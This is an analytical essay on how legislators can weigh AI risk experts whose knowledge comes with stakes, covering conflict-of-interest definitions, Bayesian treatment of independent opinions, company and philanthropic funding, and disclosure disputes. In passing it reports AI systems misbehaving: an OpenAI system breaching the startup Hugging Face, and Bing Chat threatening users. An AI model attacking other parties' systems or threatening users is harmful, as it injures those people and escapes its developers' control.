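# Expertise and independence among AI risk experts

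## What expertise and independence mean, and why they conflict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislators have to decide how dangerous these systems are and what rules to set, and citizens have to judge those decisions. Few people in either group can check claims about AI risk themselves, so the rest have to choose whom to believe. Many of the people best placed to assess the risks also stand to gain or lose from the conclusion.

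A New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 showed the difficulty. As Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know," and added that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026), three of the four company witnesses held policy posts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Council members had no way to check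 Coxon's claim by examining the AI systems themselves.

National legislators are hardly better off. Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) reports that chatbots, when asked how many politicians could question the AI companies on equal terms, counted one of Britain's 650 MPs and four members of the US Congress. A chatbot's count is poor evidence. The column's comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is more useful, because almost everyone who understood the derivatives that caused the crash worked at the firms that were failing.

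### Three kinds of expertise

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He compares experts with eyewitnesses, whom a juror can judge by opportunity (were they at the scene?) and ability (do they have good eyesight?). Both questions also apply to AI experts, and a third arises because much of the argument about AI concerns things that have not happened yet.

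Opportunity corresponds to private information, meaning facts about AI systems that only the company and those it admits can see, such as unpublished test results and incident logs. A company lawyer who reads every incident report has plenty of this information but may be unable to train a model or forecast anything. People outside the company have to ask for it. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation to get details of an attack that OpenAI's system had carried out on another company, as Boston 25 News describes in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see what they would need to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's own detailed report, which it had already published.

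Technical skill is the ability to build, test and analyse AI systems. A university researcher who trains small models and has never been inside a frontier company can be highly skilled and still know nothing about what staff at those companies have seen.

Judgment about risk and the future is the ability to say how likely an event is, and how bad it would be, when there is little evidence. A forecaster with a good record on elections and epidemics may have this without being able to program. Forecasting AI progress requires this kind of judgment. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting, told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). No internal document could contain that answer. Private information and technical skill may help a forecaster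 reach it, but it is unclear how much. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts share most of the cognitive biases of novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This sweeping claim is most plausible for long-range forecasts, which can take years to check, and least plausible for engineering work that can be tested the same day.

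Here, an insider is someone who works for a frontier AI company and sees unpublished information about its systems. An outsider has neither the job nor the access, but may still have something to gain. Being an insider guarantees only access to private information, not an understanding of the systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025, in a passage that Prospect quotes, that the field does not understand how its own creations work.

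### What a conflict of interest is

A stake is anything a person gains or loses depending on what people conclude about AI, such as salary, shares, grants, customers or access. It creates a conflict of interest when others rely on the person's judgment and the stake could improperly influence that judgment.

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. As quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), it defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A US Institute of Medicine committee changed the definition slightly in a 2009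 report. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of that report, requires only that the circumstances create a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict can therefore exist even if the secondary interest sways no one, and the committee calls finding one "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

Dugan's Wall Street Journal article on the New York hearing ends with a notice that the newspaper's owner, News Corp, licenses content to OpenAI and has a commercial agreement with Google. The newspaper therefore has a conflict of interest when it covers either company. Nothing in the article suggests that the conflict affected it, and it includes OpenAI's "I don't know".

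The committee rejected two common replies from people who are told they have a conflict: that others should look at their record, and that others should judge their conclusions on the merits. The first fails because outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and trying to do so is intrusive. The second fails because most people who depend on a professional's conclusion cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. This second problem matters more in AI than in medicine, since some of the damage in dispute is irreversible.

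The committee also explained that rules concentrate on money because regulators can measure it, not because it corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. An AI researcher who built a reputation on predicting disaster, or on mocking such predictions, also has a secondary interest, but no disclosure form will record it. Machine learning researchers have rarely used such forms anyway. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found explicit conflict-of-interest statements in only three of more than 10,000 conference papers from 2015 to 2019, although 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company.

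### Independence from whom, and of what

Experts are independent if they have no stake in the conclusion and are not controlled by anyone who does. They can be independent of one party and not of another. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. Leaving made him independent of the company, but he now runs a small research nonprofit, and nonprofits need funders. A university laboratory can lack independence from its funders even if nobody in it has ever worked for a company.

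A scientist at a public agency may have no company salary and no grant to renew, but still answers to political superiors. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing to act* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". A federal evaluator whose findings supported such limits would contradict the head of the government that pays for the evaluation.

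Statistical independence is a different idea altogether. It describes the relation between two opinions, and it determines how much a second opinion adds to a first. Goldman works this out with Bayes' rule. Let H be some claim, say that a particular AI system can break out of its test environment, and let X and Y be two experts who both assert it. On hearing X, a listener should multiply the odds on H by

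P(X asserts H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, given that H is false).

On hearing Y as well, the listener should multiply again, by

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X would assert H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is 4, and a listener who began at even odds moves to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and worked separately, the second ratio is also 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and the listener reaches about 94%. If Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 80%. Goldman also shows that Y's agreement can provide no evidence even if Y copies X only some of the time. If Y goes along with X on 40% of occasions, whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to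 agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by running a separate experiment or by looking hard for flaws in X's reasons.

Experts can have no stake in AI and still not be statistically independent of each other, or have a stake and be independent. If two academics with no money in AI both took their view from the same company report, they amount to one opinion. Two engineers at rival companies who ran separate tests may amount to two, at least to the extent that they base what they say on the tests rather than on the shares they hold. If they base it on the shares, they have a shared bias, an error that a whole group makes in the same direction, and adding a third engineer will not average it away.

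### Evidence about the experts themselves

When a legislator learns that a witness holds shares in an AI company, the legislator learns something about how far to trust the witness, but nothing about AI. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's judgment is rather than about the question itself. The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot called Aisha who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling lucid. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. It seems reckless for her to fly on, even though her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

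Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) distinguishes this from ordinary new evidence. An updated weather forecast may give me reason to expect less sun tomorrow, but no reason to think I reasoned badly yesterday. Many philosophers think Aisha should become less confident about the fuel. Others think the altimeter should affect only her opinion of her own reasoning, and that her belief about the fuel should follow the gauges.

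Most of that dispute is irrelevant for a legislator, who is more like someone on the ground hearing Aisha's answer by radio. The listener cannot see the gauges and has only her word, which is less reliable because of her altitude. Unlike hypoxia, which could push her sum either way, a stake usually biases a judgment in one direction. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a detective who is a friend of the suspected butler and so leans towards thinking him innocent. Anyone who knows about the friendship knows to discount the detective's conclusions that favour the butler.

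Goldman asks what a novice can go on when two experts disagree, and lists five sources of evidence:

- The arguments that each expert gives. Much of the content will be beyond the novice, who may still notice that one side keeps leaving objections unanswered. Fluency is a poor guide, because people can rehearse it.
- Agreement from other experts, which counts only so far as their opinions are statistically independent in the sense above.
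- Appraisals by people competent to judge the experts, including formal credentials.
- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records. Goldman thinks this may be the best source of all. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone standing in the street on the day can see whether the prediction was right.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that legislators ask five questions that closely match Goldman's list, on the ground that people who cannot judge what to believe can still judge whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, agrees that novices cannot settle the issue themselves, but doubts that they reliably do any better by assessing the experts.

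Interests are thus one of the five items on Goldman's list, and he attaches conditions to their use. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should prefer the other. Real disputes seldom meet these conditions, and politicians often ignore them. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Washington dismissing apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab. If the warnings do serve the companies' finances, that is a reason to give them less weight, but it is not evidence that the systems are safe. Track records would be a better test, but they work badly for the gravest claims. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 can be checked when the time comes, but a forecast of extinction can only be proved wrong, since nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true.

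### The argument

Knowledge and stakes tend to arrive together because the same company controls both. It decides who sees its unpublished results, and the ordinary way in is a job, which comes with a salary and often with shares. Put as an argument, the problem runs:

1. Legislators and citizens must rely on experts to judge the risks of frontier AI.
2. The people who know most about frontier AI have stakes in what others conclude about it.
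3. People without such stakes know less.
4. So legislators and citizens must accept either bias or ignorance.

The first premise holds only if novices cannot answer the questions that matter and experts answer them better than chance. Neither condition always holds. Anyone can find out that an AI system broke into Hugging Face. Some decisions may not depend on the disputed probability of catastrophe. If Dwyer is right that a 1% chance is as unacceptable as a 20% chance, a council can act without knowing which estimate is correct. How much risk to accept is also not a technical question. Robert Dahl argued in 1985, writing about nuclear strategists, that specialists have no special standing in moral and political judgment.

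The second premise can be true only if "know most" means the same thing throughout. If it means having private information, the premise is true almost by definition, since nearly everyone with that information is inside the companies or has access on the companies' terms. If it means having technical skill or good judgment about the future, the premise is a factual claim that has to be checked by counting. The premise also establishes only that the stakes exist. For the stakes to cause bias, they must change what experts say by enough to matter and in a direction that a listener cannot simply correct for.

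The third premise is only that outsiders know less than insiders, which is not enough to support the conclusion. Outsiders may still know enough for the question at hand, as a building inspector can judge a house while knowing less about it than the builder. The argument requires a stronger premise, that outsiders know too little for the decision being made. Whether that is true may differ between a question about one system's test results and a question about the next ten years.

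Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if bias and ignorance are the only options. This assumes that the biases of a group's members can't offset one another, and that no one can have access without a stake. Witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the New York council that they supported third-party evaluators. The strongest version of this idea is the embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who assesses a company from within, with access to its internal systems. If embedded evaluators can stay independent, the conclusion is false.

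## Who knows most about frontier AI, and what they stand to gain

People with private information about frontier AI nearly always have a stake in it. People with technical skill often do too, because many skilled researchers outside the companies receive company funding. Of the three kinds of expertise, judgment about the future is the least tied to the companies.

### What only the companies can see

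*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of data that AI companies keep to themselves: logs of how people use the systems, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shape a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. The companies also have the models before anyone else. An outsider who wants to know whether a new model can help someone break into a computer network usually has to wait for the launch, when the company has already decided to sell it. Even then, the outsider sees only a few conversations, while the company can see how all its customers use the model.

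The gap between what AI companies and outsiders know is clearest after an incident. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on it. Users posted the threats online, but outsiders never learned which technical and management decisions had led to them.

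Staff with this knowledge may not be free to share it. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

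Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure what this does to research. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Using an OpenAI model to read titles and abstracts, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439. The total may count the safety papers twice, because it is the sum of those papers and a category labelled "all generative AI".

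Strauss and colleagues then searched for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers mentioned any of them. The team divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. They counted six company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, flattery and similar effects on behaviour, and none of these dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots. Company research concentrated on how models behave before release.

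Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a preoccupation with existential risk. Their figures only partly support this. The universities did hardly better, although they had no product to protect. On factual accuracy, the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities (24 against 28), despite publishing less than half as many overall. A keyword search of abstracts will also miss some relevant work. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that university researchers could not get the data. Without a chatbot's usage logs, for example, they cannot write a paper about how many of its users are becoming dependent on it.

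### Where the technical skill is

Technical skill is more widespread than private information, but over two decades much of it moved into companies. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI professors companies hired from universities rose eightfold.

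Figures like this usually come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to university departments. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* notes that response rates have ranged from 61% to 83%, and that its figures cover only graduates who found work in academia, government or industry. "Industry" also includes banks and carmakers, so the 70% is not the share of graduates who joined frontier AI companies.

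The trend has since changed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. The report also says that industry's share stayed flat, which cannot be exactly right if academia took all the growth. If 70 of every 100 graduates had gone into industry in 2022, adding 22 who all went into academia would have reduced industry's share to 57%. Whether the share stayed flat or fell, new PhDs are no longer moving away from universities.

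Researchers can do less with their skills if they lack computing power. Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as universities'. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide that year, while US government agencies outside defence set aside $1.5 billion for it. By 2024 companies produced 90% of notable AI models, according to an earlier AI Index cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

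### What each group stands to gain

The table gives the usual position of five groups. Individuals differ, and some people belong to two or three groups at once.

| Group | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose | Which way the stake pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of frontier AI companies | Unreleased models, training records and incidents, usually only in their own area | Salary, shares, career | Towards the view that AI is powerful, valuable and safe enough to sell |
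| University researchers with company ties | How the systems work in general, plus whatever a company agrees to share | Grants, computing power, data, second jobs | Away from questions and conclusions that the company would dislike |
| Safety nonprofits and their funders | How to test systems and analyse risks, sometimes with early access | Grants for the nonprofits, and in some cases AI shares for the funders | Towards the view that the risks are serious, and towards leniency to companies in which funders have invested |
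| Investors | Business plans and finances, with technical facts mostly second-hand | The value of their holdings | Towards fast growth and light regulation |
| Independent critics | Published research, released products and their effects on users | Reputation, readers, grants, the standing of their own profession | Towards finding harm, or towards dismissing company claims as hype |

Company staff know the most about frontier AI and often have the most money at risk, but what they stand to gain or lose depends on the question. An employee with shares gains if people believe that AI will soon do most office work, and loses if a government delays the next model. A warning that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful could raise the share price by impressing investors, or lower it by alarming regulators. Safety team members' jobs also depend on the risks being serious enough to need a team.

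Many employees also ask for things that would probably cost them money. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these workers had asked Washington to help build a plan to slow AI down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares, though less so if it also applied to their competitors.

Companies can also gain from some regulation, if it serves them better than it serves the public. Political scientists call this regulatory capture. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics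 in ten. These are the impressions of a small group that the interviewers chose, so they show what experts worry about, not how often capture happens.

The best numbers on university researchers' links to industry are from Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and money for doctoral study, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 32 out of 33.

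These percentages leave out the 118 professors whose websites did not list their funding. If none of them had direct company funding, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. For ties of any kind, the range is 47% to 91%. A single internship years ago counts as much as a current grant, and the four universities attract more company money than most. The data also stop in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Still, even the lowest estimate for ties of any kind means that nearly half of the professors had at some point been paid or funded by a large technology company.

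Abdalla and Abdalla worry about which questions get asked, since a professor who needs a grant will tend to propose work that the funder might support. They do not accuse these researchers of dishonesty. They also observe that critical research on a company's systems is almost impossible unless the company grants access, so academics who want to do it have to accept a conflict of interest. Even a researcher who has never taken money from a company can be afraid of losing access. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations than others and are more insular.

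Investors usually know less about the technology than engineers do, and their interest is more straightforward. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of ordinary computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him as one of several people who want strong evidence before new regulation. Casado's stake is a reason to look for other support for his argument. Some comes from others on their list, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who take a similar view but are not investors.

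Independent critics' stakes are the easiest to overlook because most of them are not financial. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) argues that philosophers have professional reasons to criticise AI. Journals are more likely to publish an article about a problem with the technology than one that praises it, and grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs study. AI has also made academics' jobs harder by filling their courses with machine-written essays, and it may threaten their status. Kumar discloses that he is enthusiastic about AI, has taken no money from the industry, and wrote the essay with support from the John Templeton Foundation, among others.

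The same test applies to Strauss and colleagues. One of the four, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, and publishers have an interest in the copyright disputes that the paper lists among the neglected risks. The paper names this affiliation on its first page, and the counts do not depend on it, but few readers would expect a publisher to have a stake in a study of AI safety research.

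### Who pays for AI safety work

Nonprofits that study the risks of AI don't sell it, and many take no money from the companies that do, but they depend on a small number of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants that come mainly from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, puts these grants for AI safety at about $336 million since 2017, or roughly 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. That estimate needs caution because the article later contradicts it, giving the same $336 million as the organisation's total for all causes since 2011. The concentration itself is not in dispute, and Coefficient Giving has published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

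According to the newsletter, other large sources include Longview Philanthropy, with $198 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $150 million since 2019. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs the latter. Many of these funders' grants go to the same organisations. Public money is not fully separate from private funding either, because the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

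Dependence on so few donors can make a nonprofit's income very unsteady. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies ways to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings. The filings do not include the donors' names or a reason for the fall, which may only reflect the timing of large grants. Still, after a year like that, a director has good reason to care what the next funder thinks.

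The founder of another safety group, Coordinal Research, wrote that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He wrote this after Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, so he had a grievance. But his account is consistent with the figures, and with a May 2026 job advertisement in which Coefficient Giving said one new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year.

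Some donors have also invested in the companies their grantees study. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part, according to Anthropic's announcement. These investments don't show what either man holds today, and shares promised to charity create a different incentive from shares the owner means to keep. Family and career ties matter as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

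None of these relationships is secret. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many of the funder's employees have social ties to the AI safety community. The newsletter found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced any grant, but complained that nothing would prevent such influence. The ties are still a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition.

The two kinds of stake push safety nonprofits in different directions. A group that exists to reduce the risks of AI would struggle to raise money if it concluded that the risks were small, which is a reason to expect it to lean towards alarm about AI in general. If its donors own shares in Anthropic, or are friends with the company's staff, it also has a reason to criticise Anthropic less. A nonprofit could do both, warning of catastrophe while treating Anthropic as the responsible exception.

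SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, seems to fit the pattern just described. Tallinn is its main funder, its advisory board includes an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, and it publishes its method. This evidence is consistent with honest ratings in which Anthropic really is ahead of weak competitors. It is also consistent with a mild bias toward Anthropic, since lowering every company's score would leave the order unchanged. An outsider would have to redo the ratings to tell which is correct. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has no published policy on conflicts of interest.

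A few organisations have tried to raise money from a wider range of sources. METR, which tests advanced models, has sought donors outside the usual network, but it still depends on AI companies for access to their models.

The link between AI shares and safety funding may soon become much stronger. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The newsletter estimates this could be $37.8 billion, based on reported shareholdings and the company's valuation. The founders have named no recipients. If even a small part goes to AI safety, nonprofits that have never dealt with Anthropic will have a stake in its share price, because a fall would shrink their future grants.

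### What experts disclosed, and when

Readers can take an expert's interests into account only if they know about them. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not mention. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had between them co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI regulation might affect.

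In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. They did not name the companies. Some of the ties were well known in the field, but a legislator who saw only a list of university posts would have had no reason to look them up.

The argument does lean toward the five authors' interests, but that does not make it wrong. Casper and colleagues identified no company ties for twelve of the authors, and the article also called for a registry, incident reporting and more testing by outsiders, which companies do not always welcome. Disclosing the ties would have taken one sentence and changed none of this. Without that disclosure, a reader who later learns of the ties has to wonder why they were left out.

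In the second case, the missing information was who had paid for a test. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring what AI systems can do. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. After that announcement, Epoch revealed for the first time, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had paid for the work. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

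OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

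Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but the result lost value as evidence. Readers had thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and the company with the most impressive score turned out to have commissioned it and to hold most of the answers. If readers had known this from the start, they might still have believed the 25%, but they would have wanted to see the score on the separate set first.

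The third case concerns a whole discipline. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose relevant ties to industry. About 170 people had signed it by the time O'Connor and Callender (2026) explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that drew attention away from the dangers of smoking. Much of that research was sound, but the industry got what it wanted by choosing which questions to fund.

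The letter quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) covers ties such as jobs, consultancy, grants and investments, as well as unpaid consulting, access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) reproduces O'Connor's statement to the journal Science that connections between philosophy and industry had grown greatly in the previous five years.

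Few of the objections were to disclosure itself. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, said he would be happy for readers to know about it, but he asked what would come next, since some journals had stopped reviewing papers with tobacco funding. Callender answered that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, although he thought cutting ties was right in special cases such as tobacco. Another philosopher, Patrick Lin, signed the letter but worried about the burden. He asked whether a paid conference trip would count, and pointed out that the same reasoning could require authors to reveal their politics or religion.

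Kumar's objection goes further. He accepts that authors should disclose industry money, but thinks the letter's signatories overreach by asking about personal relationships and calling for disclosures on papers already in print. His main complaint is that they focus on industry funding when the field's one-sidedness is the larger problem. He argues that the great majority of work in AI ethics is already hostile to AI, so a few authors with industry funding make the field more balanced. He also suspects that some signatories want to keep industry-funded work out of journals.

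Callender replied that a small number of industry-backed researchers can do great damage even when most of their field disagrees with them. A handful of scientists, including the physicist Fred Singer, had a large effect on public doubt about climate change. This is a good answer to the claim that minorities do not matter, but it does not answer Kumar's point about career incentives. The climate scientists whom Singer opposed turned out to be right, and it is not yet clear which side is right about AI. Neither Callender nor Kumar gave figures for how many philosophers take industry money or how much of the literature is critical. Callender linked to Abdalla and Abdalla's survey but noted that it was already dated and its dataset very small. The survey also counted computer scientists, not philosophers.

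## How jobs, shares and funding change what experts say

Readers can know that an expert has a stake without knowing whether it changed what the expert said. An AI company can influence its staff's testimony in at least five ways without anyone lying, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, paying researchers in cash instead of shares will not help if the company's lawyers have blocked their paper.

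| Route | What an observer would see if it were at work | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins and who stays | Staff held the company's views before they joined, and people with other views turn down jobs or leave | Listen to people who left or never applied |
| Which questions get researched | Sound papers that cluster on topics useful to the company | Fund work on the neglected topics elsewhere |
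| What staff may publish | Staff say things in private, or after leaving, that their papers leave out | Give researchers a right to publish |
| The opinions of colleagues | New staff move towards their team's views, whether or not they hold shares | Seek opinions from people in other circles |
| The pull of money | People with the same information and colleagues disagree when their shareholdings differ | Pay in cash, or give the opinion less weight |

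### Who joins and who stays

A company can end up with honest employees who are all wrong in the same direction. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a project with a 10% chance of destroying the world, where people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the project seem acceptable, all its staff will sincerely believe in it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people with high estimates may never apply.

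An OpenAI employee commenting on the essay as leogao thinks such selection is real. According to leogao, many people who fear that AI will cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, those who care a lot often leave because of the stress, and OpenAI rarely fires anyone for holding such views.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work), and that only about 16 were left. He thought people were "individually giving up". Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Anyone who questioned the remaining safety staff after these departures would probably have missed the most dissatisfied people.

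Selection of staff can push different companies in different directions. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI but also think a company like Anthropic should build it. In July 2026, staff at several companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking Washington to help prepare for a possible slowdown. According to a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged his employees to do so.

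Insiders disagree about what their colleagues believe. leogao guesses that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not take the risk of extinction seriously. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Each may be right about the people they know. If a council heard from only one of them, its impression of opinion inside the companies would depend heavily on which one.

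### What gets studied and published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39%) were about better ways to train AI systems on human feedback, a method that also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. None dealt with limiting the harm from a system inclined to act against its developer's intentions, or specifically with dangers that arise when AI systems interact. Only one involved building a simple example of a deceptive or otherwise misbehaving model on which to test safety methods.

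Commercial value probably explains some of this. leogao says safety work gets a huge boost inside OpenAI if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. But 19 of the 80 papers were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, and its commercial use is less obvious. The count also leaves out any work the companies didn't publish, and it is more than two years old.

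As with the tobacco industry's research, the choice of topics could be biased even if all 80 papers were sound. A legislator would not find this bias by checking each paper for errors.

Companies also decide which results their staff may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. He said most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. He added that researchers who expect a refusal may not start a project, so publication rules also affect which questions they study. A former researcher also told the magazine that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

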